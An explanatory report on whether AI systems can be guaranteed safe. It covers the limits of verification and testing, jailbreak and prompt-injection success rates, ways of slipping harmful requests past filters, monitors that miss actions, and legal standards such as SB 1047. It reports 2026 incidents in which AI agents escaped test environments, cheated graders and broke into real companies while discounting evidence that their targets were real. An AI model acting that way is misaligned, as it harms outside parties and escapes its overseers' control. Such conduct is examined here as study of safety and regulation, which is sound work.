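No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print something harmful. If one existed, we could use it to tell whether any program *P* eventually stops. We could write a new program that runs *P* silently and prints something harmful once *P* has finished. The new program would do harm only if *P* stops, so checking it for harm would tell us whether *P* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

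This rules out a checker that works on every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. A program that answers every question with "ask your pharmacist" is obviously harmless, and the seL4 team succeeded partly because it wrote its code with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They used Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned, then proposed building models from components with proven properties.

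Rice's theorem also assumes programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its prompts and answers is finite, so in principle someone could try every prompt. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. Nobody will ever try that many, but the question is still decidable. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the kind of program the theorem covers.

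More recent theorems deal with language models directly. In 2023 Wolf and colleagues showed that if a model has any chance of behaving badly in some way, then some prompt makes that behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it more likely. They assumed that the model acts like a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part that a prompt can separate. If this assumption holds, training that only makes a behaviour rarer will not stop a determined attacker. The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, and a strict limit on prompt length could also block the attack.

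Filters also have limits. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a user can ask for an answer in a code that the filter cannot read, or split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers. In 2025 Ball and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some models any filter that runs much faster than the model will miss some harmful prompts. The attacker hides the request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. A developer could avoid this problem by giving the filter as much computing power as the model, but that would cost more.

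These theorems rule out a guarantee from some designs, such as light retraining or a filter that uses little computation, but leave other designs open. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Benchmarks* that it is NP-complete even to verify that a language model starts every sentence with a capital letter. But a developer could guarantee this without verifying the model, by passing each answer through a few lines of ordinary code that capitalise the first letter of every sentence, and proving that code correct. This works because capital letters are easy to specify, whereas nobody knows how to write equivalent code for preventing harm.

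### The arithmetic of testing

Without a proof, developers rely on tests. If a model fails with an unknown probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out values of *p* for which this chance is less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the largest plausible *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

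If aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours were applied to conversations with a model, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show that the model met it. If one trial failed, the developer would need about 4.7 billion trials in total, with no other failures.

Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what a test drive can show. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the car fails at most three times per million miles.

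A developer could run three billion trials, because software allows thousands of conversations at once. The model in the pharmacy example handles three billion in a month. Judging the answers is harder. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need about 25,000 working years. Another AI model could judge them, but then the bound would cover only the failures that the second model recognises, and models with similar training may miss the same failures.

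Even a very low failure rate produces many failures when enough people use the product. A service that handles a billion conversations a day will fail about a thousand times a day if it fails once per million conversations, and about once a day if it fails once per billion. To demonstrate the rate of one in 3.6 trillion that it needed, the developer in the pharmacy example would have to run about 11 trillion trials without a failure, which is about 300 years of its current traffic.

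The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations the model will have in use, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Three billion random tests have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including that prompt. But if one person finds it and posts it online, thousands can use it the next day. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for months, and that users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that someone could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. The statistical certificates that Levy and Perl propose don't cover deliberate attacks.

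The way people use a system also changes when nobody means any harm. People may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a regulator can then learn less from the earlier test miles. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that a firm building on another company's model may not control when that model changes. The pharmacy chain might test its chatbot thoroughly in March and unknowingly offer customers a different model in April.

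Stanovsky and colleagues go further and argue that no benchmark of any size can show how a model will behave in future. They say crash tests work because physics implies that a car which protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, and deep learning has no comparable theory. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on a few requests, where all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help". A toy that refuses any request containing that word passes the test, then gives bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using it.

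The toy example shows how a poorly chosen test can mislead, but the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. A large random sample of real requests supports the 3/*n* bound for more requests of the same kind, without any theory of how the model works. Extending the result to new kinds of requests does require a theory, and a model that millions of people use will keep receiving such requests.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

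Dalrymple and colleagues agree that tests alone cannot provide strong guarantees, and they propose a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

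The verifier can check each output before anyone uses it, without analysing the neural network that produced it. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a newer programming language. The verifier then tries to prove that the two programs do the same thing. If it finds no proof, the system can discard the translation. The method suits code because "do the same thing" has a fairly exact meaning for programs.

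Medicine is much less suitable. For a system that diagnoses patients, the paper proposes a world model of the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. Nobody has a model of the body that is accurate enough. To verify a pharmacy chatbot, the developer would need such a model, along with reliable information about each customer's health and what the customer will do with the advice.

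Critics have focused on this gap between the model and the world. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things, and that the most feared threats, such as engineered pathogens, involve biology too complex to model in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even with a perfect understanding of physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

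They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps still guarantees safety with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But that guarantee weakens with each step. If ε is one in a million, it falls to 37 per cent after a million steps.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument has some force when the concern is an AI takeover. However, a plan requires an accurate picture only of the situation it exploits, while a safety proof requires one of every situation the system might meet. Some harms, such as bad advice about doses, also require no planning. Their best reply is probably that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world,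 and that a world model makes them explicit. A regulator could then examine the assumptions one by one, which is useful even if some are wrong.

The programme is still mostly research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority and describes world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct". The verification tools available in 2026 could serve as parts of a verifier for small systems. No general-purpose chatbot has the kind of guarantee the programme aims for.

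Formal proofs now take much less human work to produce. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over the specialist work of writing them in the coming years. By late 2026 AI systems were proving long-standing conjectures in mathematics, in a form that a computer could check line by line. AI has also helped with network verification. Ladner and colleagues report that two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, by having Anthropic's Claude write the code over two months. Eight of the 13 tools, not including Vibecheck, gave at least one wrong answer on the main track or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

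A checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it. But the checker confirms only that the system being verified meets the specification as written. AI systems can propose specifications and find cases where two specifications conflict, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, but people still have to decide which one expresses what the law should protect.

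No prover, however capable, can prove a false claim. The model in the pharmacy example gives dangerous advice about once in ten million conversations, so it is impossible to prove that it never does. A better prover might find the failures sooner, as the verifiers found 47 in the collision-avoidance networks. The developer would then have to repair the model or restrict what it does.

Restricting a model may be more promising than proving how it will behave. Of the behaviours on Russell's list, copying itself to other computers is probably the easiest to rule out. A developer could run the model on machines whose only link to the outside is a small program, and prove that this program connects only to approved addresses, without proving anything about the model itself. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses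 in the hardware. The proof would also offer no protection once a developer published the model's parameters, and restricting connections would not prevent defamation.

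## How often do deployed systems fail despite safeguards?

The pharmacy chatbot's failure rate of one in ten million is invented, and developers rarely publish real failure rates for ordinary use. Most published figures come from deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, or from tests that send it requests it should refuse. A 10 per cent failure rate on such a test indicates how reliable the safeguards are under pressure, but it does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

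### Deliberate attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems since 2023. Its experts pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, counts safeguards as having failed only if one method works across a range of malicious requests and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI had found such a method for every system it tested.

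Jailbreaks had become harder to find. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find one for a leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. Other subjects were often much easier to attack, and basic, widely known methods worked on some very recent models. Models answered a few malicious requests without a jailbreak. There was less progress with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can easily remove their safeguards.

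More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences. If so, a legal duty could make models a good deal safer, but they could still fail.

The hours of expert work needed to jailbreak a system measure difficulty rather than failure rate, and the difficulty can fall again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

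The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers had made safeguards more robust but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. It described progress on worst-case behaviour as slow. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate at about 50 per cent when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds just under 7 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes thirty attempts would get past the safeguards about seven times in eight, even though they stop about 93 per cent of individual attempts.

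Developers can make failures less frequent by combining safeguards. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured attacks in which someone inserts their own instructions into the material an AI agent reads. With no defences, 73.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A content filter cut that to 41.0 per cent, a second layer to 23.4 per cent, and the full set of defences to 8.7 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were among the most sophisticated. Even with that reduction, the developer would still be in breach of an absolute duty to keep the system safe.

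Safeguards can also work much less well when a model is used in a new setting. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) reported tests of recent OpenAI models controlling physical equipment. The tasks were harmful or adversarial, and a run counted as a failure if it reached an unsafe state. Between 72 and 94 per cent of runs failed, depending on the model and its configuration. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was openly harmful. GPT-6 Astra failed more often at high reasoning effort (94 per cent) than at low (72 per cent), probably because more reasoning made it better at completing the task. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 35 runs per configuration, so the smaller differences between models mean little.

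### Scores on safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. Regulators like benchmarks because they are cheap to repeat and produce a number, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act incorporate them. Many safety benchmarks send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance. They also found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate, which ignores how bad each failure would be.

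A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make harmful requests. For each kind of harmful request, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by that kind's share of real queries. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of requests about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05 per cent of queries and sexual content for 5.93 per cent. The formula therefore predicts one self-harm failure in about 90,000 queries of all kinds, and one sexual content failure in about 110. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula.) The predicted failure rates differ by a factor of about 800, compared with about seven on the benchmark. A regulator would also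 need to weigh severity, since sexual content is usually less dangerous than advice on self-harm.

Tests also need a judge, usually another AI model, to decide which answers count as harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two such judges. They agreed almost perfectly about when a model had wrongly refused a harmless request, as when Llama 2 declined to help a programmer "kill" (stop) a Python process. The correlation between their verdicts was 0.99 in those cases, but only 0.36 on borderline answers to harmful requests. A developer could therefore pass or fail a legal test depending on which judge the regulator chose.

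The wording of a request matters too. Levy and Perl cite a figure of 5 to 20 per cent for the effect of rewording, which comes from an experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues. The researchers took 160 harmful requests, ten from each of 16 categories, from a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They used software to produce 20 versions of each request, changing the formatting and the introductory words but not the content. They put all the versions to 11 small and medium-sized open-weight models, and an AI judge assessed the 35,200 answers. The experiment did not include leading models or measure how often models switched between refusing and obeying.

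Each model received 20 safety scores, one for each way of wording the requests. The 5 to 20 per cent figure is the gap between a model's best and worst scores. The gap was at least five percentage points for most models, and only Mixtral 8x7B had a 20-point gap. For that model, at least 32 of the 160 requests must have got a less safe answer under the worst wording than under the best. Changes of wording may affect many more requests than that, because two wordings can produce the same score while failing on different requests.

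Some of the gap could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on different days. But when the researchers compared the wordings in pairs, a median of 11 out of 45 comparisons showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about two.

This is a serious problem for certification. Suppose a law set the pass mark at 90 per cent refusals, and a model scored 93 per cent with one wording and 88 per cent with another. Whether it passed would depend on the examiner's choice of words, and the public would use other words anyway. Trying all 20 wordings and counting only the worst score would be a much better test. But Stanovsky and colleagues add that when developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark, the model tends to learn the benchmark's quirks. They would rather have regulators ignore benchmark scores and require human oversight wherever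 a malfunction would be grave, as in medical diagnosis. If that rule covered the pharmacy's chatbot, a pharmacist would have to check its answers. Under Learned Hand's formula, the developer could do without a similar safeguard, a doctor reading every reply.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence is an AISI study from April, which found that the phrasing of a question still affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a milder failure than helping a smuggler, but the finding suggests that models are still sensitive to wording.

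### Intrusions into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other computers, which is one of the behaviours that Russell says should force a model off the market.

In July, during OpenAI's internal security tests, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

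The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the grading software to require more. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about it.

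OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three intrusions, and the company found a fourth in August. In all four cases, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

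In the earliest case, in January, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same episode. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

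In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, since the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September after rerunning parts of the episodes with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence against continuing the task and had pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

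These findings count against a rule that Dalrymple and colleagues considered, which would forbid a chatbot from giving advice it "believes" to be harmful. A similar rule for actions would have been very hard to apply to Mythos 5, which attacked real companies while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

The assessment is also relevant to reasonable care. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version trained without these exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. A court applying the negligence standard, unlike one applying an absolute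 duty, would have to decide whether a reasonable developer with the same information would have made the same choice. It could well decide that one would have.

Other laboratories had similar cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. AISI had its own incident in late July. Its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test attempts, some of them aimed at real people. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so this time no misconfiguration was involved.

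The intrusions at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened in tests that ran without the full safeguards of a released product, so they don't show how often those safeguards fail. Anthropic checked its own safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its cyberattack filters would have blocked all three, and a separate safeguard in its programming tool, which blocks individual dangerous actions, would have caught two. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions.

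A law that applied only to deployed models would not have covered these tests. Requiring safety literally "at all times" would cover them, but developers have a good reason to switch safeguards off in testing, because they need to find out what a model can do before its public release. The legislature could instead require developers to seal the test environment, since an inspector can check a network connection far more easily than a model's judgement. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

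Approval before release would have helped less. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe because it had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, a later version. An AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour in these runs. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described some part of its surroundings as fake.

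Anthropic reports no failures on some tests. In a set of simulated programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out of its test environment, whereas Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs. But by the rule of three, even 150 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 2 per cent. The safety report for Mythos 5.1 and its sister model, Fable 5.1, still records occasional biased reasoning. None of these developers claims that its models never fail. Newer models are not always better. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

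### Incidents per what?

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. In August the company found a seventh. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no others as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 even though the number of known intrusions had risen. AISI's count comes to about one unsanctioned action for every six attempts.

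These figures do not give the probability that a deployed model will break into someone's computer. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to know how often its models in use have internet access, a task they cannot complete and unclear limits on what they may do, and it says it does not know this.

The number of failures is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the first two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Investigators initially thought one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluation group, later put the number at roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A tally of incidents would still count that attack once, just as *Supply chains*, a page of the AI Incident Database, lists AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions as a single incident.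 METR has documented dozens more cases across the major companies and, according to The Decoder, wants developers to log them systematically. Lawsuits over harm to users reveal other failures, but also without a count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

Aviation regulators could calculate their limit of one failure in a billion flight hours because they had records of both accidents and hours flown. A duty to report AI incidents would give regulators a record of failures but not of hours of use. Developers could supply the hours from their usage logs, but they would have to sort them by task, because an agent has far fewer chances to break into a company in an hour of drafting emails than in an hour of testing network security.

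## What standard of safety do AI laws set, and what became of stricter bills?

No AI law in force in Europe or the United States treats every harmful answer, or every intrusion like those of 2026, as a violation. Legislators have assumed that models will sometimes fail, and have argued about how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. Some bills were stricter than the laws that followed. The best known, California's SB 1047, went through three safety standards in about five months before the governor vetoed it.

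### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and penalising them for it. Its other safety rules allow for some failure. The most detailed ones apply to "high-risk" systems, those used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, or built into products that already need safety checks. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

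Article 9 does not say who judges whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, it also certifies its own compliance. An outside body checks many of the systems built into products, and a national authority may later disagree with the provider or the outside body. The Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but it contains no figure like aviation's one in a billion, so each provider initially chooses its own thresholds.

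The wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to "at all times". A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. If 99 per cent accuracy is appropriate for a system, it must stay about 99 per cent accurate for as long as it is in use, and the remaining errors are lawful throughout.

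One provision, Article 82, does depend on results. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system endangers people's health or safety despite complying with the Act, the authority must require the company to remove the danger. This is stricter than reasonable care, because complying with the Act is no defense. However, the duty begins only when the authority acts, and the company has not broken the law before then.

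The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The article does not specify how much the developer must reduce these risks. Its standard is probably closest to reasonable care. Article 9 may require slightly more, since it refers to what is technically feasible and does not mention cost.

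Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The pharmacy's chatbot may fall into the second group, if regulators treat software that advises patients on doses as a medical device. Its provider would then have to justify one dangerous answer in ten million as an acceptable residual risk, and might well succeed.

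### A Chinese rule that sounds absolute

China's rules for public chatbots are stricter as written. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid services from generating content that incites subversion or promotes terrorism, along with several other kinds of content, and they make no exception for providers that took care to prevent it. An earlier draft also required all generated content to be true and accurate, but the final text only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

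The test before release is much looser than the ban. Under technical requirements from 2024, which later became a national standard, a provider must put at least 1,000 sample questions to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. A model can therefore pass while giving unacceptable answers to one test question in ten, although the same answers may break the ban once the service is public. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, take it down and correct the model. The ban therefore works largely as a duty to correct failures, and officials can decide when to punish them. In British factories, there was a similar gap between the law on fencing and the machines actually in use.

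South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but it does not require AI systems to be safe at all times.

### California's positive safety determination

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It dealt only with disasters, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. At first it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others expected to perform as well.

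The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the March 2024 version of the bill, which required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it could enable one of the listed disasters in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests was not enough, because the developer also had to allow for outside experts modifying the model later.

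The determination was optional, though having to reasonably exclude a possibility is close to having to prove safety. A developer that could not make it could still train the model if it guarded against theft and misuse, built in a way to shut the model down and followed a written safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and add reasonable safeguards before release. The bill prohibited training or release only where an "unreasonable risk" of disaster remained. Meeting the bill's strictest standard therefore exempted a developer from the other duties, and a later draft that spring renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption".

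Suppose a developer estimates a 2 per cent chance that its next model will be able to give real help with a biological weapon. It cannot reasonably exclude that possibility, so it does not qualify for the exemption and must train the model under safeguards. If tests then reveal the capability, it may still release the model, as long as filters and other measures reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

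Under the March version, a developer that wrongly made a positive determination in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not apply if the determination had been unreasonable.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to one. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have the same duties. Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), sets out the new standard. Before training, a developer needed a protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Before release, it had to assess the model and add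 safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. By then the bill applied only to models whose computing power had cost more than $100 million, or to substantially retrained versions of them.

The June standard was weaker than a guarantee in two ways. A guarantee would require proof that a model posed no risk of mass casualties. The bill allowed a reasonable level of risk, and it required justified confidence, not proof, that the model stayed within that limit. If the limit were a yearly chance of one in 100,000, again an invented figure, a developer would need justified confidence that its model's risk was no higher. The bill named no figure, so developers had to guess what limit a court would set.

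### Vouching for an untested model

Much of the opposition criticized a stricter standard than the bill set. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary the Washington research institute published two days before the veto, found that opponents often described the bill as making developers "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. A group of researchers at Caltech called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible", which was accurate as a description of AI testing. But when their letter appeared, the bill required reasonable assurance, which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

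The criminal penalty was similarly exaggerated. Developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, promoted the idea that they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California requires stating something one knows to be false, as Brookings explains, so a wrong prediction about a model would not have qualified.

The opponents had a better argument about timing. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from a technology industry association, objected that developers had to certify a model's safety before they began testing it. Testing is how developers discover what a model can do. They can extrapolate from smaller models, but a claim that a model not yet built will lack a capability is a forecast, and often nobody knows whether it will have that capability.

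The Chamber's page omits the alternative route, which let a developer that could not vouch for its model train it under safeguards. That route was a good answer in March but a weaker one in June, when the exemption disappeared and every developer needed reasonable assurance before training. But developers now had to vouch for their own plans, including the tests they would run and the conditions under which they would shut the model down, rather than for what the model would be capable of. A careful developer could do that without knowing how the model would turn out, although listing every relevant test in advance would have been hard.

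The Chamber also complained that a developer would answer for anything anyone did with its model. It quoted an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. An attacker with poor English asks a model to write a professional email in the name of a water plant's IT director, then uses the email to steal passwords and break into the plant. No developer could tell from the request that it was part of an attack. But the bill's definition probably excluded this case, because the model's capability had to make the disaster significantly easier, and the attacker could have found someone else to correct his English.

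Developers of open-weight models had more reason to worry about the bill. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If such a model had a dangerous capability, its developer would have struggled to give reasonable assurance about anything that happened after release. But Brookings also said that ordinary negligence law might already make such a release unlawful, in which case the bill would have changed little.

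### Reasonable care, and a veto

Wiener amended the bill again in August 2024. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. They also required developers to record their specific tests before deployment instead of before training, when it might not be possible to specify them, which conceded a good part of the argument about timing. Finally, they removed the penalty of perjury.

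Calvin attributed the amendments as a whole to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Brookings thought that the false claims that the bill required a guarantee had probably helped to remove its actual standard, "reasonable assurance".

The change of wording matters most when something goes wrong despite careful work. Suppose the developer with the 2 per cent forecast tests its model thoroughly by the standards of the day, misses the dangerous capability and releases the model. Under reasonable care, a court would ask whether other competent developers would have found the capability. If they would not have, the developer has complied. Under reasonable assurance, a court could also ask whether the tests justified confidence in the model. If even the best available tests were too weak to justify it, the developer should have waited, so a standard of assurance can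 stop a release that a standard of care would allow.

Brookings agreed that reasonable assurance was probably the stricter standard, but noted that courts had much less experience with it than with reasonable care, which judges have applied for hundreds of years. The change to reasonable care gave developers a more predictable duty, though probably a looser one.

According to Brookings, Anthropic requested the other important amendment, a limit on lawsuits filed before any harm had happened, and the final bill let the attorney general sue only when a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Calvin described the limit as applying to civil penalties and as a response to worries about premature enforcement. Brookings thought it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. The bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster. But a developer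 that ignored this duty would have paid no penalty unless a critical harm occurred or was imminent, so the state would mostly have enforced the duty after harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not reject the bill's aim, and the press release of the same day, Governor of California (2024), quotes him accepting a responsibility to protect Californians from "potentially catastrophic risks".

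The veto is therefore poor evidence about absolute duties. By the time the bill reached Newsom, it required only ordinary care from the few companies that could spend $100 million on training a model, and Brookings pointed out that negligence law already required that of them. The episode does show that even a modest duty can fail politically when it applies specifically to frontier developers and takes effect before a disaster.

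A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. It creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty for breaches (Governor of California, 2025). It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, but they choose the level of risk that the framework accepts. The law is much closer to a disclosure requirement than to an absolute duty of safety.

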